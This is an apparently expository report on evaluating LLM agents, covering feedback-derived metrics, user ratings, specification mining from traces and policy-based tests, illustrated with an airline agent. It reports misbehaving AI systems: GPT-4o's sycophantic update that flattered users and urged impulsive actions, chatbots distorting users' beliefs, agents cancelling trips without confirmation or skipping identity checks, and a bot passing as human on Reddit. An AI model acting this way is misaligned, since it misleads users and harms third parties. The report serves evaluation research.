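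Redundancy is also an odd thing to minimise. A trait can lack a matching aspect because two metrics overlap or the judge made a mistake, but also because the commenter didn't notice the behaviour or didn't bother to mention it. When Zhu and colleagues applied AutoLibra to a puzzle game, redundancy stayed between 47% and 59%, so around half of the judge's verdicts concerned things no commenter had raised. If the airline's users never mention identity checks, AutoLibra will not derive a metric for them, and a metric that a developer added by hand would count as almost entirely redundant.

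AutoLibra's metrics can be more specific than experts' own lists of failures, but they can also miss failures that the experts found. The developers of WebVoyager, one of the web datasets, had put 44% of failures under "navigation stuck". AutoLibra replaced this category with four narrower metrics, such as recovering from errors and avoiding repeated steps, which are easier to act on. But it produced no metric for misreading the screen, which the developers had blamed for 25% of failures. The commenters had read the runs as text, so they could not see this kind of mistake.

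### Did the metrics improve the agents?

In the puzzle game Baba Is AI, the player has to win partly by changing the rules. In each of three rounds, two members of the team commented on 18 runs, derived metrics, and rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on those metrics, ignoring whether it won. The agent's success rate on the 34 tasks not used in this process rose from 33% to 53%. The study did not compare this method with having engineers read the same runs and improve the prompt without metrics, so some of the gain may simply come from three rounds of careful attention.

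A second experiment did compare the metrics with an alternative, a judge that looked only at whether the agent had reached its goal. The team trained a small web-browsing model on the 10% of its runs that scored best on the metrics, and repeated this twice. Success on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Choosing the training runs with the judge brought no significant improvement. The gain from the metrics is modest, but it required comments on only 18 runs per round.

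### One user's wish or a rule for everyone?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. The objection justifies changing that user's recipe, but not making all pasta recipes vegan. The study collected critical comments from real chatbot conversations and used a language model to judge whether each one should apply to every future user with the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. Turning every complaint into a criterion would therefore produce about as many personal preferences as general rules.

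The comments still helped models fix answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to improve the criticised answers with and without the comment. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while the weaker model fixed it in 53% with the comment and 26% without it. But when only the answer written with the comment fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one.

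The 34% is uncertain because another LLM judge decided which answers counted as fixed, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a version of the experiment with deliberately planted errors, agreement with people was much better, at 0.81, but the judge that compared answers still failed to prefer the corrected one in 45% of the stronger model's cases. So a team should not discard a user's complaint merely because an LLM judge finds no improvement when the agent acts on it.

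Experts who discuss a case together can do some of the sorting themselves. Software projects such as Linux and Kubernetes hold public reviews of major design proposals before anyone builds them. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents find flaws in such proposals, derives its criteria from these reviews. It covers 58 proposals, whose discussions averaged 94 comments from 15 reviewers.

The benchmark has two types of criterion. An agent meets a deficiency criterion by finding a problem that the reviewers raised, and a revision criterion by proposing the solution they reached. A suggestion becomes a revision criterion only if the reviewers agreed on it. For example, one Kubernetes proposal let each application set how long it could hold scarce processors while waiting for more. Reviewers objected that administrators, not applications, should control how a cluster shares its resources.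 Their objection supports a deficiency criterion even if they didn't agree on a remedy.

Language models had trouble with this distinction. Three models drafted criteria from each discussion, and one of them merged and refined the drafts. Two researchers then checked all 1,709 resulting criteria against the discussions and changed or removed 412 (24%). One criterion they removed would have required a mechanism that participants had only suggested.

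*SLR-Eval* also differs from AutoLibra in how it treats points the reviewers didn't mention. An agent gets neither credit nor a penalty for raising a point that matches none of the criteria, because the reviewers may have missed a real flaw. It loses marks only for contradicting what they decided. This seems safer for the airline too, since identity checks may matter even if nobody complains about them.

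Suppose the airline's supervisors discuss the traveller's credit in an internal thread. They agree that the agent should have asked what the user wanted but disagree about whether a sick parent justifies a credit. The airline can then adopt a criterion that the agent should ask first and record the credit as an open question. However, it may have few such threads. The benchmark includes only proposals that maintainers eventually accepted after substantial discussion, and the reviewers had worked on their projects for 4.3 years on average. Even a settled discussion only shows what the insiders agreed on, and they can be wrong.

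### Ratings, repeated questions and silence

When users don't comment, the airline may still have a rating, a repeated question or a conversation that stops abruptly. Recent studies suggest that ratings, the most direct of these signals, can be a poor guide to whether the agent did its job.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers on the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*. The raters didn't know whether the agent had succeeded. They gave 40 of the conversations a satisfaction score of at least 5 out of 7, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%). It had failed in 57.3% of all 150, so the conversations that satisfied the raters were about as likely to be failures as the rest. Forty conversations is a small sample, but the correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 was slightly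 negative (−0.15).

An LLM judge that was given the customer's goal and the tool calls did much better. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all those it graded. A model that rated how the conversations felt scored those with anxious and sceptical simulated customers 1.2 points apart, even though agents succeeded equally often with both groups.

The human raters in this study were outsiders reading a transcript, whereas a real customer eventually finds out whether the refund arrived. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested whether knowing the outcome makes ratings more accurate, using a language model to play the users of an agent that operates websites. The simulated user rated each run when the agent reported back, and again after checking the site. After the check, the probability that a random successful run was rated higher than a random failed one rose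 from 0.62 to 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But checking the site also lowered the ratings of some correct runs. When users had asked only for a draft or wanted to review the action first, and the agent rightly stopped there, satisfaction fell to 1.86 out of 5 once they saw that nothing on the site had changed.

There is less evidence from real users. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared users' ratings of coding agents with seven benchmarks. Differences in ratings between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 correlated at 0.66 with differences in their benchmark scores, but for Claude 4 and GPT-5 the correlation was −0.18. Both figures are very imprecise because there were so few benchmarks. None of these three studies compared real customers' ratings with an independent check of what the agent had done for them.

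Users also give feedback during a conversation, by rephrasing a request or correcting a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 chatbot conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, mostly criticism. People agreed reasonably well on which ones contained feedback, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Current models may well do better.

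Praise was rare, and it was less helpful than one might expect because, as Liu and colleagues found, users in one dataset often praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful requests. Rewriting answers in line with users' complaints and training a model on the results helped on short test questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

Abandonment is even harder to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user leaves.

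The 79% overstates how often users let a failure pass when they could have objected. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations, which consisted of one message and one answer, the user wrote nothing after seeing the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign from the user was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages and found far fewer failures, still mostly without a sign from the user. But no user saw the new answers, so this doesn't show how people react to current models. Abandoned conversations are worth reading, but abandonment alone should not count as a failure, because a user who leaves after one reply may be angry or may have got exactly what they needed.

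### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can mislead more seriously when a company trains a model on them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

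The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In training, a reward signal makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. Its written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-deployment checks did not test for it.

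The episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and said that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The trial is clearer evidence, because users approved of a model that the company withdrew within days. An airline could make the same mistake, because travellers will give a thumbs-up to an agent that hands out credits against the policy, and training on those ratings would teach it to hand out more.

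In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that the user is the victim of a conspiracy. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own judgment, and many of these users said they regretted it. Users evidently marked the model down only for harm they recognised. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

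### Who is missing from the feedback?

The share of negative ratings can change greatly with how many users notice mistakes, even if the agent makes the same number of them. Suppose the airline's agent gets 1,000 of 10,000 conversations wrong. Of the users who notice a mistake, 10% leave a thumbs-down, and of all the others, 2% leave a thumbs-up. If everyone with a wrong result notices, the airline receives 100 thumbs-down and 180 thumbs-up, so 36% of its ratings are negative. If only a fifth of them notice, it receives 20 thumbs-down and 196 thumbs-up, so 9% are negative.

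More ratings of the same kind would not solve this, because the airline doesn't know how many users noticed or how willing they were to respond. To learn about users who stay silent, it can have someone read a random sample of traces, or contact a random sample of customers. If it contacts travellers a month later, they will know whether the credit was usable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues likewise propose training on long-term outcomes, and recommend interviews and research that follows users across several conversations. OpenAI also planned a trial phase for volunteers before launches, but volunteers are unlikely to resemble the users who never respond.

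Asking users later does not help if they cannot discover the error. A traveller who accepts a credit may never learn that the insurance would have paid a full refund. Someone who knows the policy has to compare the trace with it, or a program has to check the database.

People affected by an agent they don't use are the hardest to include. If the agent cancels a booking for two, the other passenger may have had no say, and a clerk may have to spend an afternoon restoring it. Some people don't know an agent was involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, cites a bot that answered questions on Reddit for a week while readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. It also lists cases in which the people affected cannot undo an action or get a remedy.

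Long-term satisfaction scores would miss most of these people because they measure only users' satisfaction. The airline could collect complaints from fellow passengers and ask its clerks which of the agent's decisions they had to reverse, but it would still hear only about harm that someone had traced to the agent. To address other harm, it would have to decide in advance how the agent must treat people outside the conversation, for instance that it must not cancel one passenger's seat on another's word alone.

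## Does what an agent usually does show what it should do?

People report only some of an agent's mistakes, but its traces record every step it took. A few thousand traces will show regularities that nobody wrote down. For example, the airline's agent might always look up a booking before changing it and never refund more than the fare. Specification mining turns such regularities into rules. Software engineers developed it around 2000 for conventional programs, whose authors seldom wrote formal specifications. The project page *Specification Mining* gives its maxim as "Common behavior is correct behavior".

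### Invariants and state machines

Daikon, an early tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, looks for likely invariants, which are relationships between a program's variables that held in every recorded run. According to *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001), Daikon starts with a list of simple hypotheses, such as that a variable never changes or that one variable is always larger than another. It checks each one against the recorded runs and discards it at the first violation.

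For the airline's refund tool, two hypotheses might be "the refund equals the fare" and "the refund is no more than the fare". A single refund with a cancellation fee deducted would eliminate the first. If the agent ever refunded more than the fare, Daikon would drop the second as well instead of reporting the overpayment. Engler and colleagues remark that Daikon mainly helps people understand programs and that it had found very few errors.

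*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a specification miner meant to cope with faulty programs. It learns, in four steps, the order in which programs call a software library. For instance, a server program has to open a connection point, give it an address, listen for connections, accept each one and then close everything it opened.

1. It records each call with its inputs and result.
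2. It picks out small groups of calls that concern the same object, such as one connection, and replaces the particular values with standard names so that groups from different runs look alike.
3. It fits a state machine to the groups. This is a diagram of states and the calls that lead from one to the next, with a probability for each call.
4. It deletes the calls that runs are unlikely to pass through.

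The proposed specification is what remains, and a person should check it. The fourth step applies the maxim by treating rare behaviour as wrong.

Ammons and colleagues tried the miner on programs for X11, a system that manages windows on a screen. X11's manual has a rule in English for programs that let users cut and paste: a program that claims the selected text must pass on the time of the event that triggered the claim. The miner did not find this rule when they trained it on all the programs, because several of the programs broke the rule.

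An expert therefore took 16 of the programs one at a time, in random order. Once the miner had a plausible specification from the first program, it checked each new program against that specification, and the expert inspected those that failed. Four passed and needed no inspection. Five violated the manual's rule, two because of bugs and three for harmless reasons that the manual did not cover. The miner recovered the rule only after the expert, who already knew it, removed these five programs. It then produced a compact machine of six states that closely matched the manual.

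### Deviations as bugs

Engler and colleagues looked for bugs in the source code of operating systems, where thousands of developers follow mostly undocumented conventions. Their first technique was to look for contradictions. If a piece of code checks whether a pointer is empty and then uses it in the branch where it is empty, something is wrong, whatever the programmer intended. Looking for this kind of contradiction in one version of Linux found 205 errors and raised 40 false alarms.

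Their second technique was counting. If code nearly always takes a certain lock before changing a certain variable, the few places that don't are probably mistakes. Suppose a rule applied in *n* cases and the code followed it in *e* of them. With *p*₀ as the share expected to follow it, usually set at 0.9, the score is

z = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

For a rule kept in 97 of 100 cases, the numerator is 0.97 − 0.9 = 0.07 and the denominator is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, so the observed share is about 2.3 standard errors above the expected 0.9 (z ≈ 2.3). A rule kept in 970 of 1,000 cases scores 7.4, while one kept in all 10 of 10 cases scores only 1.1, because 10 cases are weak evidence even without an exception.

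The score ranks the exceptions, so the three places that broke the 97-in-100 rule would come above the exceptions to a weaker rule. A person reads the list from the top and stops when there are too many false alarms. Engler and colleagues used this method to find calls whose results programmers had forgotten to check for failure. It found 195 errors and raised 37 false alarms across the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems.

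They justify the method by saying that "Programmers are usually right". This was a reasonable assumption because many people had written the code, and many more had run it on their own machines, where a serious mistake tends to cause a crash. The researchers also reported almost all the bugs they found to the systems' developers, who fixed many of them. Both the assumption and the results therefore had support from evidence other than the counts.

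### A wrong refund given 95 times in 100

Suppose 100 travellers with economy tickets tell the airline's agent that a relative is in hospital. None of them qualifies for a refund under the policy, but the agent refunds 95 and refuses 5. The rule "refund the ticket if a relative is in hospital" scores (0.95 − 0.9)/0.03, or about 1.7. Engler's method would list the five refusals as possible errors, although they were the only correct decisions. The miner of Ammons and colleagues would probably delete them as rare. Daikon would reject the rule because of the five exceptions, but would accept it if the agent had refunded all 100.

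More data makes this worse. If the agent gives 950 wrong refunds in 1,000 such conversations, the score rises to 5.3, and the false rule looks better established.

The counts show what the agent usually does in a situation, but not whether it is right. Suppose the usual behaviour is right in a share *c* of situations, and deviations are spread evenly across all situations. A deviation is an error where the usual behaviour is right, but may be the correct decision where it is wrong. If *c* is 95%, at least 95% of the listed deviations are errors, so the list is well worth reading. If *c* is 60%, up to 40% of them may be correct decisions. The counts could show a 95 to 5 split with either value of *c*.

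Ammons and colleagues argue formally that if recorded runs may include incorrect ones and nobody has labelled which, any collection of runs is compatible with any specification, so there is "no basis on which to choose" one. They avoid this problem by assuming that correct runs are the likely ones. What an agent usually does is therefore evidence of what it should do only if there is an independent reason to think that most runs are correct.

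For the airline, such a reason might be that the traces come from experienced clerks whose supervisors correct them, or that someone has read a random sample of the agent's decisions and approved nearly all of them. The reason has to apply to the situation in question, because an agent that is right overall can still be usually wrong in one kind of case. Suppose the 100 hospital conversations are part of 10,000, and the agent is right in 98% of the other 9,900. It is then right in 9,707 of the 10,000, or 97%. The mined rule about hospitals would still be false, even though the agent usually complies with its policy.

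The number of runs can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Engler and colleagues compare places in the code to witnesses whose statements can be checked against each other. Programmers who work separately are reasonably independent witnesses, but 100 runs of one agent share a model and a set of instructions, so the same misreading of the insurance clause may appear in all of them. This problem arose even in the operating systems, where one faulty piece of code had been copied into 20 places and a simple count would have made it look like normal practice. Engler and colleagues caught it because the code contradicted itself.

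### State models of agents

Most agents have only a few dozen tools, so a miner can summarise their behaviour compactly. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines for twelve public datasets of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. They reduced each message in a trace to an activity, such as the name of the tool called. Each machine has a starting state and one state per activity, with a link from one activity to another if the second ever directly followed the first. They dropped any link that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of its state.

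The machines have between 7 and 43 states and take a fraction of a second to build. To measure how well a machine describes a new trace, Cho and colleagues replay the trace and record the share of its steps that the machine allows. This share, called fitness, averaged at least 0.997 on held-out traces in every dataset. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps had been shuffled, so they do not accept just any sequence of steps.

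Fitness nevertheless did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. A random successful run had a higher fitness than a random failed one with a probability of about 0.50, the same as guessing. One would expect fitness to miss the wrong refund, because the agent looks up the booking, issues a refund and replies to the user, just as it does for a traveller who qualifies. The machine also stores only the latest activity, so it can't express a rule such as "check identity at some point before any refund".

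Cho and colleagues predicted failure much better when they added information about each run, such as how often it visited each state and how surprising its steps were. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, the probability of ranking a successful and a failed run correctly rose to 0.94. But they trained this predictor on runs labelled as successes or failures, and the airline's traces have no such labels.

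One of the datasets also shows how badly the maxim can fail. In the runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes problems in software, 84.3% of attempts failed, so its common behaviour came mostly from failing runs. Cho and colleagues built a monitor that flags runs likely to fail when they are about a third complete. Its F1 score on this dataset was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that fail) and recall (the share of failing runs that are flagged).

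A second model may not supply the missing independent evidence. On τ²-Bench, one machine built from the runs of four language models allowed every step that each of them took. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the sequence of steps more than the model does. If so, two agents that use the same tools and instructions will often take the same steps, whether or not those steps are right.

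A mined model can also show a fault directly. Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used a similar method on an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. In their main example, the model showed that the agent often issued malformed commands, and that in 70% of cases it kept exploring after finding what it needed. Neither pattern would make a sensible requirement. The researchers recognised both as faults because they knew what the agent was trying to do.

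### Rules from runs presumed normal

Another approach is to collect runs known to be good and flag anything that differs from them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this to detect attacks on agents. One of its examples is an agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. From past runs, TraceAegis works out which tools must come before others and which can come in either order. A language model then summarises when each sequence is appropriate, for instance that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new run passes if its steps follow a familiar order and the situation fits the conditions for that order.

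The researchers tested TraceAegis on this clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs followed a sequence of steps not found in the normal runs. The others followed a familiar sequence for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same model without the mined rules scored 0.850 and 0.842. In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 deliberately disturbed sequences, although the paper doesn't give a false alarm rate for that test.

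These good results show that mined rules can detect departures from known good behaviour. But the experimenters knew that the normal runs were good because they had generated them from valid requests and tools that responded as expected. An airline that mined rules from last month's traffic couldn't be sure that its agent had behaved correctly in those runs.

TraceAegis also cannot correct mistakes in its normal data, because by design new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove them. If the airline's supposedly normal traces contain a single run in which the agent issued the refund before checking the user's identity, the system may learn that the two steps can come in either order, and later runs cannot correct this. In Daikon, by contrast, a single bad run can remove a rule that should have stayed.

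### Tests made from the agent's own replies

Two recent systems, both from largely the same research group, write tests for an agent based on what it did in conversation. They send the agent messages and read its replies, but can't see its instructions, tools or database.

The first is AgentEval, which Lin, Yu and colleagues published in July 2026 in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. A language model plays the customer in 12 to 16 exploratory conversations. AgentEval then labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and links consecutive activities to form a workflow graph. It searches this graph for boundaries, the points where a correct agent must check something before it goes on. It then writes tests that try to get past them, for example by saying "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. An LLM judge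 reads each test conversation and decides whether the agent passed.

In trials on four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-Bench, up to 50 such tests covered an average of 39 to 46 different boundaries per agent. Tests written from the same conversations without the graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. Across all agents and five repetitions, people confirmed that boundary tests had exposed a real fault in 43 test runs. In one, a user asked to cancel a business-class trip worth $8,872, and the agent cancelled it immediately without asking for confirmation. The user changed their mind in the next message.

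In that case, the graph only showed where to test, and a language model wrote down what a careful agent should do there. Lin and colleagues state that their mined model "cannot judge correctness itself".

AgentEval also writes functional tests, which replay a successful conversation and check that the agent gives the same prices and other facts as before. One of these tests caught the airline agent quoting $100 for two bags that were within the free allowance. If the agent had made this mistake during the exploratory conversation, the test would have required the $100 quote and failed an agent that correctly said the bags were free. The paper acknowledges this risk.

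In October, *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented a second system that looks for rules the agent states in words. When the airline agent refuses to move one flight of a booking to economy, it may explain that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. The system turns this explanation into a general statement with a condition and an expected behaviour, stores it with the original reply, and writes a test for it. It also writes tests that alter the request, for example, by leaving out a required detail.

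The method explicitly assumes that the agent complies with its policy in most conversations, so that its replies mostly show the expected behaviour. To find out how often the resulting tests were right, Lin and colleagues had another language model check whether the agent's instructions, tool code and knowledge base defined everything each test expected.

| Domain | AdaT²: tests with behaviour defined by the documents | AgentEval: same measure | Planted faults found by AdaT² | Planted faults found by AgentEval |
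|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 83.3% | 55.6% | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Retail | 77.2% | 66.3% | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Banking | 81.7% | 68.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Telecom | 62.7% | 47.7% | not tested | not tested |

Between 22% and 36% of AgentEval's tests were reasonable but relied on general ideas of good service that were not in the documents, such as asking for a missing value. For AdaT², the share was 3% to 12%. If these tests count as valid, AgentEval had a higher share of valid tests than AdaT² in three of the four domains. The checking model's judgements matched a human expert's on 85% of a sample of 60 tests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

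The researchers planted each fault by rewriting one passage of the policy in the agent's instructions. AdaT² found all eight faults in the airline domain and half of those in retail, where it missed changes to rules such as the accepted reasons for cancelling an order. It had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, which explains part of its advantage. A fault counted as found only if a test passed on the original agent and failed on the altered one. This measures how well the tests detect departures from the original agent. If the original had contained the fault, a test based on its behaviour would have passed on the faulty agent and failed on the repaired one.

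AdaT² does not depend on frequency as the older miners do, because a single reply can be enough for a statement. The agent has the policy in its instructions and will usually paraphrase it accurately, which is the right kind of independent reason to trust the reply and probably explains much of the 63% to 83%. But the airline also has the policy and could extract rules from it directly, which limits what the method can add. An agent that has misread the policy will state the misreading just as clearly. If it wrongly tells travellers that it refunds tickets when a relative is in hospital, AdaT² may write a test that requires the refund.

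### Gold's theorem

Several of these papers cite a 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold on the limits of learning from correct examples alone. In Gold's setting, a learner receives only correct sequences, one at a time, and every correct sequence eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses a rule. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right rule and keeps it from then on. Gold proved that no single learner can succeed for every rule that a finite state machine can express.

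For example, suppose the airline either sets no limit on how often a traveller may change a booking, or sets a limit at some unknown number. The learner sees correct runs with one, two and three changes. A cautious learner always guesses that the limit is the largest number seen so far. If there is no limit, it will keep revising its guess forever. A bolder learner concludes after seeing these three runs that there is no limit. If the limit is three, no later correct run will reveal the mistake, because every run within the limit also fits the guess that there is none.

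The theorem therefore rules out only a method that is guaranteed to find the exact rule, for every rule of this kind, from correct runs alone. Learning can still succeed in easier cases. If the airline knows there is a limit and that it is at most five, the cautious learner will eventually settle on the right number. A run with a fourth change that a supervisor has marked as wrong would also help, because it is a negative example.

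A miner can also aim for less than the exact rule. Ammons and colleagues looked for an approximation to the probabilities of different runs. Even that is computationally hard in general, so they used an algorithm that works in practice but comes without a guarantee. Cho and colleagues only try to find out which activities can directly follow each other, and for that they can prove how much data is enough. If a machine has *r* links and each appears in at least a share *p* of traces, then with independent traces

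*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

traces will reveal all the links with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 links, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 693 traces.

That guarantee concerns what the agent does. The papers on agents call any run that occurred a "positive example", even if it failed. This is fair if the aim is to describe the agent's behaviour. If the aim is to learn what the agent should do, only correct runs are positive examples, and the traces aren't sorted into correct and incorrect. The learner in Gold's theorem is therefore in a better position than the airline, because it receives only correct examples.

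The wrong refund is a separate problem from the one Gold identified. Narrowing the choice of rules avoids Gold's problem but doesn't make the examples more reliable. A learner choosing between only two rules, "refund in hospital cases" and "don't refund in hospital cases", would still pick the wrong one if it treated the agent's 95 refunds as correct examples.

### What mined rules are good for

Mined rules are still useful when nobody treats them as the standard of correctness. They work well as regression checks, which compare a new version of the agent with the old one. If the share of refunds in hospital cases drops from 95% to 40% after an update, the airline should know about it, whatever its policy is. The check should report the change and let a person decide whether it is a fault, because correcting the old mistake would also trigger the check.

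A mined rule can also be a hypothesis for someone to confirm. If the agent refunds economy tickets in 95 of 100 cases where a relative is in hospital, a supervisor can decide whether it should, and that one answer covers all 100 conversations. This review is essential because generalising from observations is logically unsound and mining tools commonly infer false specifications (Gabel and Su, 2012, *Testing Mined Specifications*).

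The supervisor should see some of the refusals next to the refunds, with neither group labelled as errors. It would be better still to ask the supervisor for the rule before showing the counts, since people's criteria can drift towards what they have seen an agent do. The airline can also combine frequency with other evidence, such as whether clerks later reversed the refunds. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006), a follow-up from Engler's group, combines many kinds of evidence to infer specifications for conventional software.

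The third use is finding inconsistencies, which doesn't require the majority to be right. In Linux, Engler and colleagues found 55 functions that treated a certain input as an untrusted address from a user, and two that read from it directly. All of them served the same purpose, so the two treatments could not both be safe. The airline could look for similar conflicts between what its agent says and does, such as saying it must check the user's identity and then issuing a refund without doing so. It could also compare travellers in the same position who received different decisions.

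Two different results may both be acceptable, so the airline has to compare cases that are alike in the ways that matter, and its policy largely determines what those are. In the 100 hospital cases, the tickets and circumstances were the same, so the conflict between 95 refunds and 5 refusals is a good reason to investigate. The airline would have to consult its policy to learn that the 5 refusals were right.

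## How much do written policies and instructions settle?

Developers have usually written down part of what counts as correct behaviour before an agent handles its first request. The system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives at the start of every conversation, often contains the company's policy. Tool descriptions list what each tool does and which inputs it accepts, and the user's request adds the goal of the run. In *τ²-Bench*, the airline agent's instructions set out the conditions for cancelling a ticket and include a warning that the cancellation tool does not check them. The agent therefore has to apply the policy itself, and an evaluator can use the same text to check whether it did.

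### Rules copied from the instructions

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that makes this check automatically. It works in three stages.

1. AgentPex converts a trace into a common format that holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages, including tool calls and their results.
2. A language model lists the rules in the instructions. Output rules govern what the agent tells the user, such as a ban on subjective comments. Transition rules govern the order and combination of steps, such as making only one tool call at a time. A separate list holds pairs of tool calls that must never follow one another. Rules about the inputs to each tool come straight from the tool descriptions. The model also reads the user's request and predicts which tool calls the agent should make and what they should achieve.
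3. LLM judges compare the trace with these lists and give scores from 0 to 100, while ordinary code looks for the forbidden pairs. The overall score is a weighted average, but it cannot exceed the lowest score on any of the most important checks.

In the second stage, the model may list only concrete rules stated explicitly in the instructions, excluding general good practice, and it returns an empty list if it finds none. It must copy the exact sentence for each transition rule. The airline instructions yielded 68 output rules and 36 transition rules.

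This restriction doesn't extend to the predicted plan, which is the model's own idea of how to carry out the request. In one trace, a customer with seven bookings asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent did so and got full marks from *τ²-Bench*. AgentPex gave it 85 because it made four subjective or overly polite remarks, wrote to the customer on four occasions while calling a tool, and didn't look up the bookings again after cancelling them. The first two complaints are based on the instructions, but the third comes from the predicted plan. Checking the bookings again may be sensible, but an airline that never asked for this might not consider it a fault to skip it.

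Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 *τ²-Bench* traces from three models that newer ones have since replaced. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. But 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's traces were for writing to the user while calling a tool, which seldom harms a traveller. Some rarer violations were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini went ahead with account changes without checking the customer's identity.

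The evidence that AgentPex reads rules correctly is encouraging but limited. Reviewers upheld all 13 of the reported violations they checked, but a sample this small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. Of ten extracted rules, nine matched the instructions and one left out a condition. Omitting a condition can reverse a verdict. If "cancel if the traveller has insurance that covers the reason" is extracted as "cancel if the traveller has insurance", a cancellation for an uncovered reason would pass when it should fail.

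### Given, When, Then

AgentPex can only judge what happened in the traces it receives. If no uninsured traveller has asked to cancel, the airline can't tell from its traces whether the agent would refuse. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up such situations deliberately. It writes each rule in a form that software developers use for tests: Given certain conditions, When something happens, Then the agent must, may or must not do something.

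One sentence of policy can yield several of these rules. The airline agent may cancel a ticket if

*C* = *C*₁ or *C*₂ or *C*₃ or *C*₄,

where the four conditions are a booking made within the last 24 hours, a flight that the airline cancelled, a business ticket, and insurance that covers the reason. Each condition gives one rule that permits cancelling. The agent must refuse only if all four conditions fail:

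not *C* = not *C*₁ and not *C*₂ and not *C*₃ and not *C*₄.

The insurance condition fails if the traveller has no insurance or has insurance that doesn't cover the reason for cancelling, so AgenTest derives two rules that forbid cancellation. A test that checked only for missing insurance would wrongly fail an agent that cancelled a ticket the traveller had bought an hour earlier.

To set up the Given part, AgenTest turns each condition on the database into a field, a comparison and a value, such as "cabin = economy". It then looks for a booking that fits these conditions and alters one if necessary. A language model playing the traveller supplies facts that the database lacks, such as the reason for cancelling. AgenTest built tests for 504 of its 551 rules.

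It runs each test once with a traveller who simply makes the request, then twice more with a more difficult traveller, who might state something false as fact or narrowly fail a condition. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the simple requests exposed 6 faults, while all three rounds together exposed 89.

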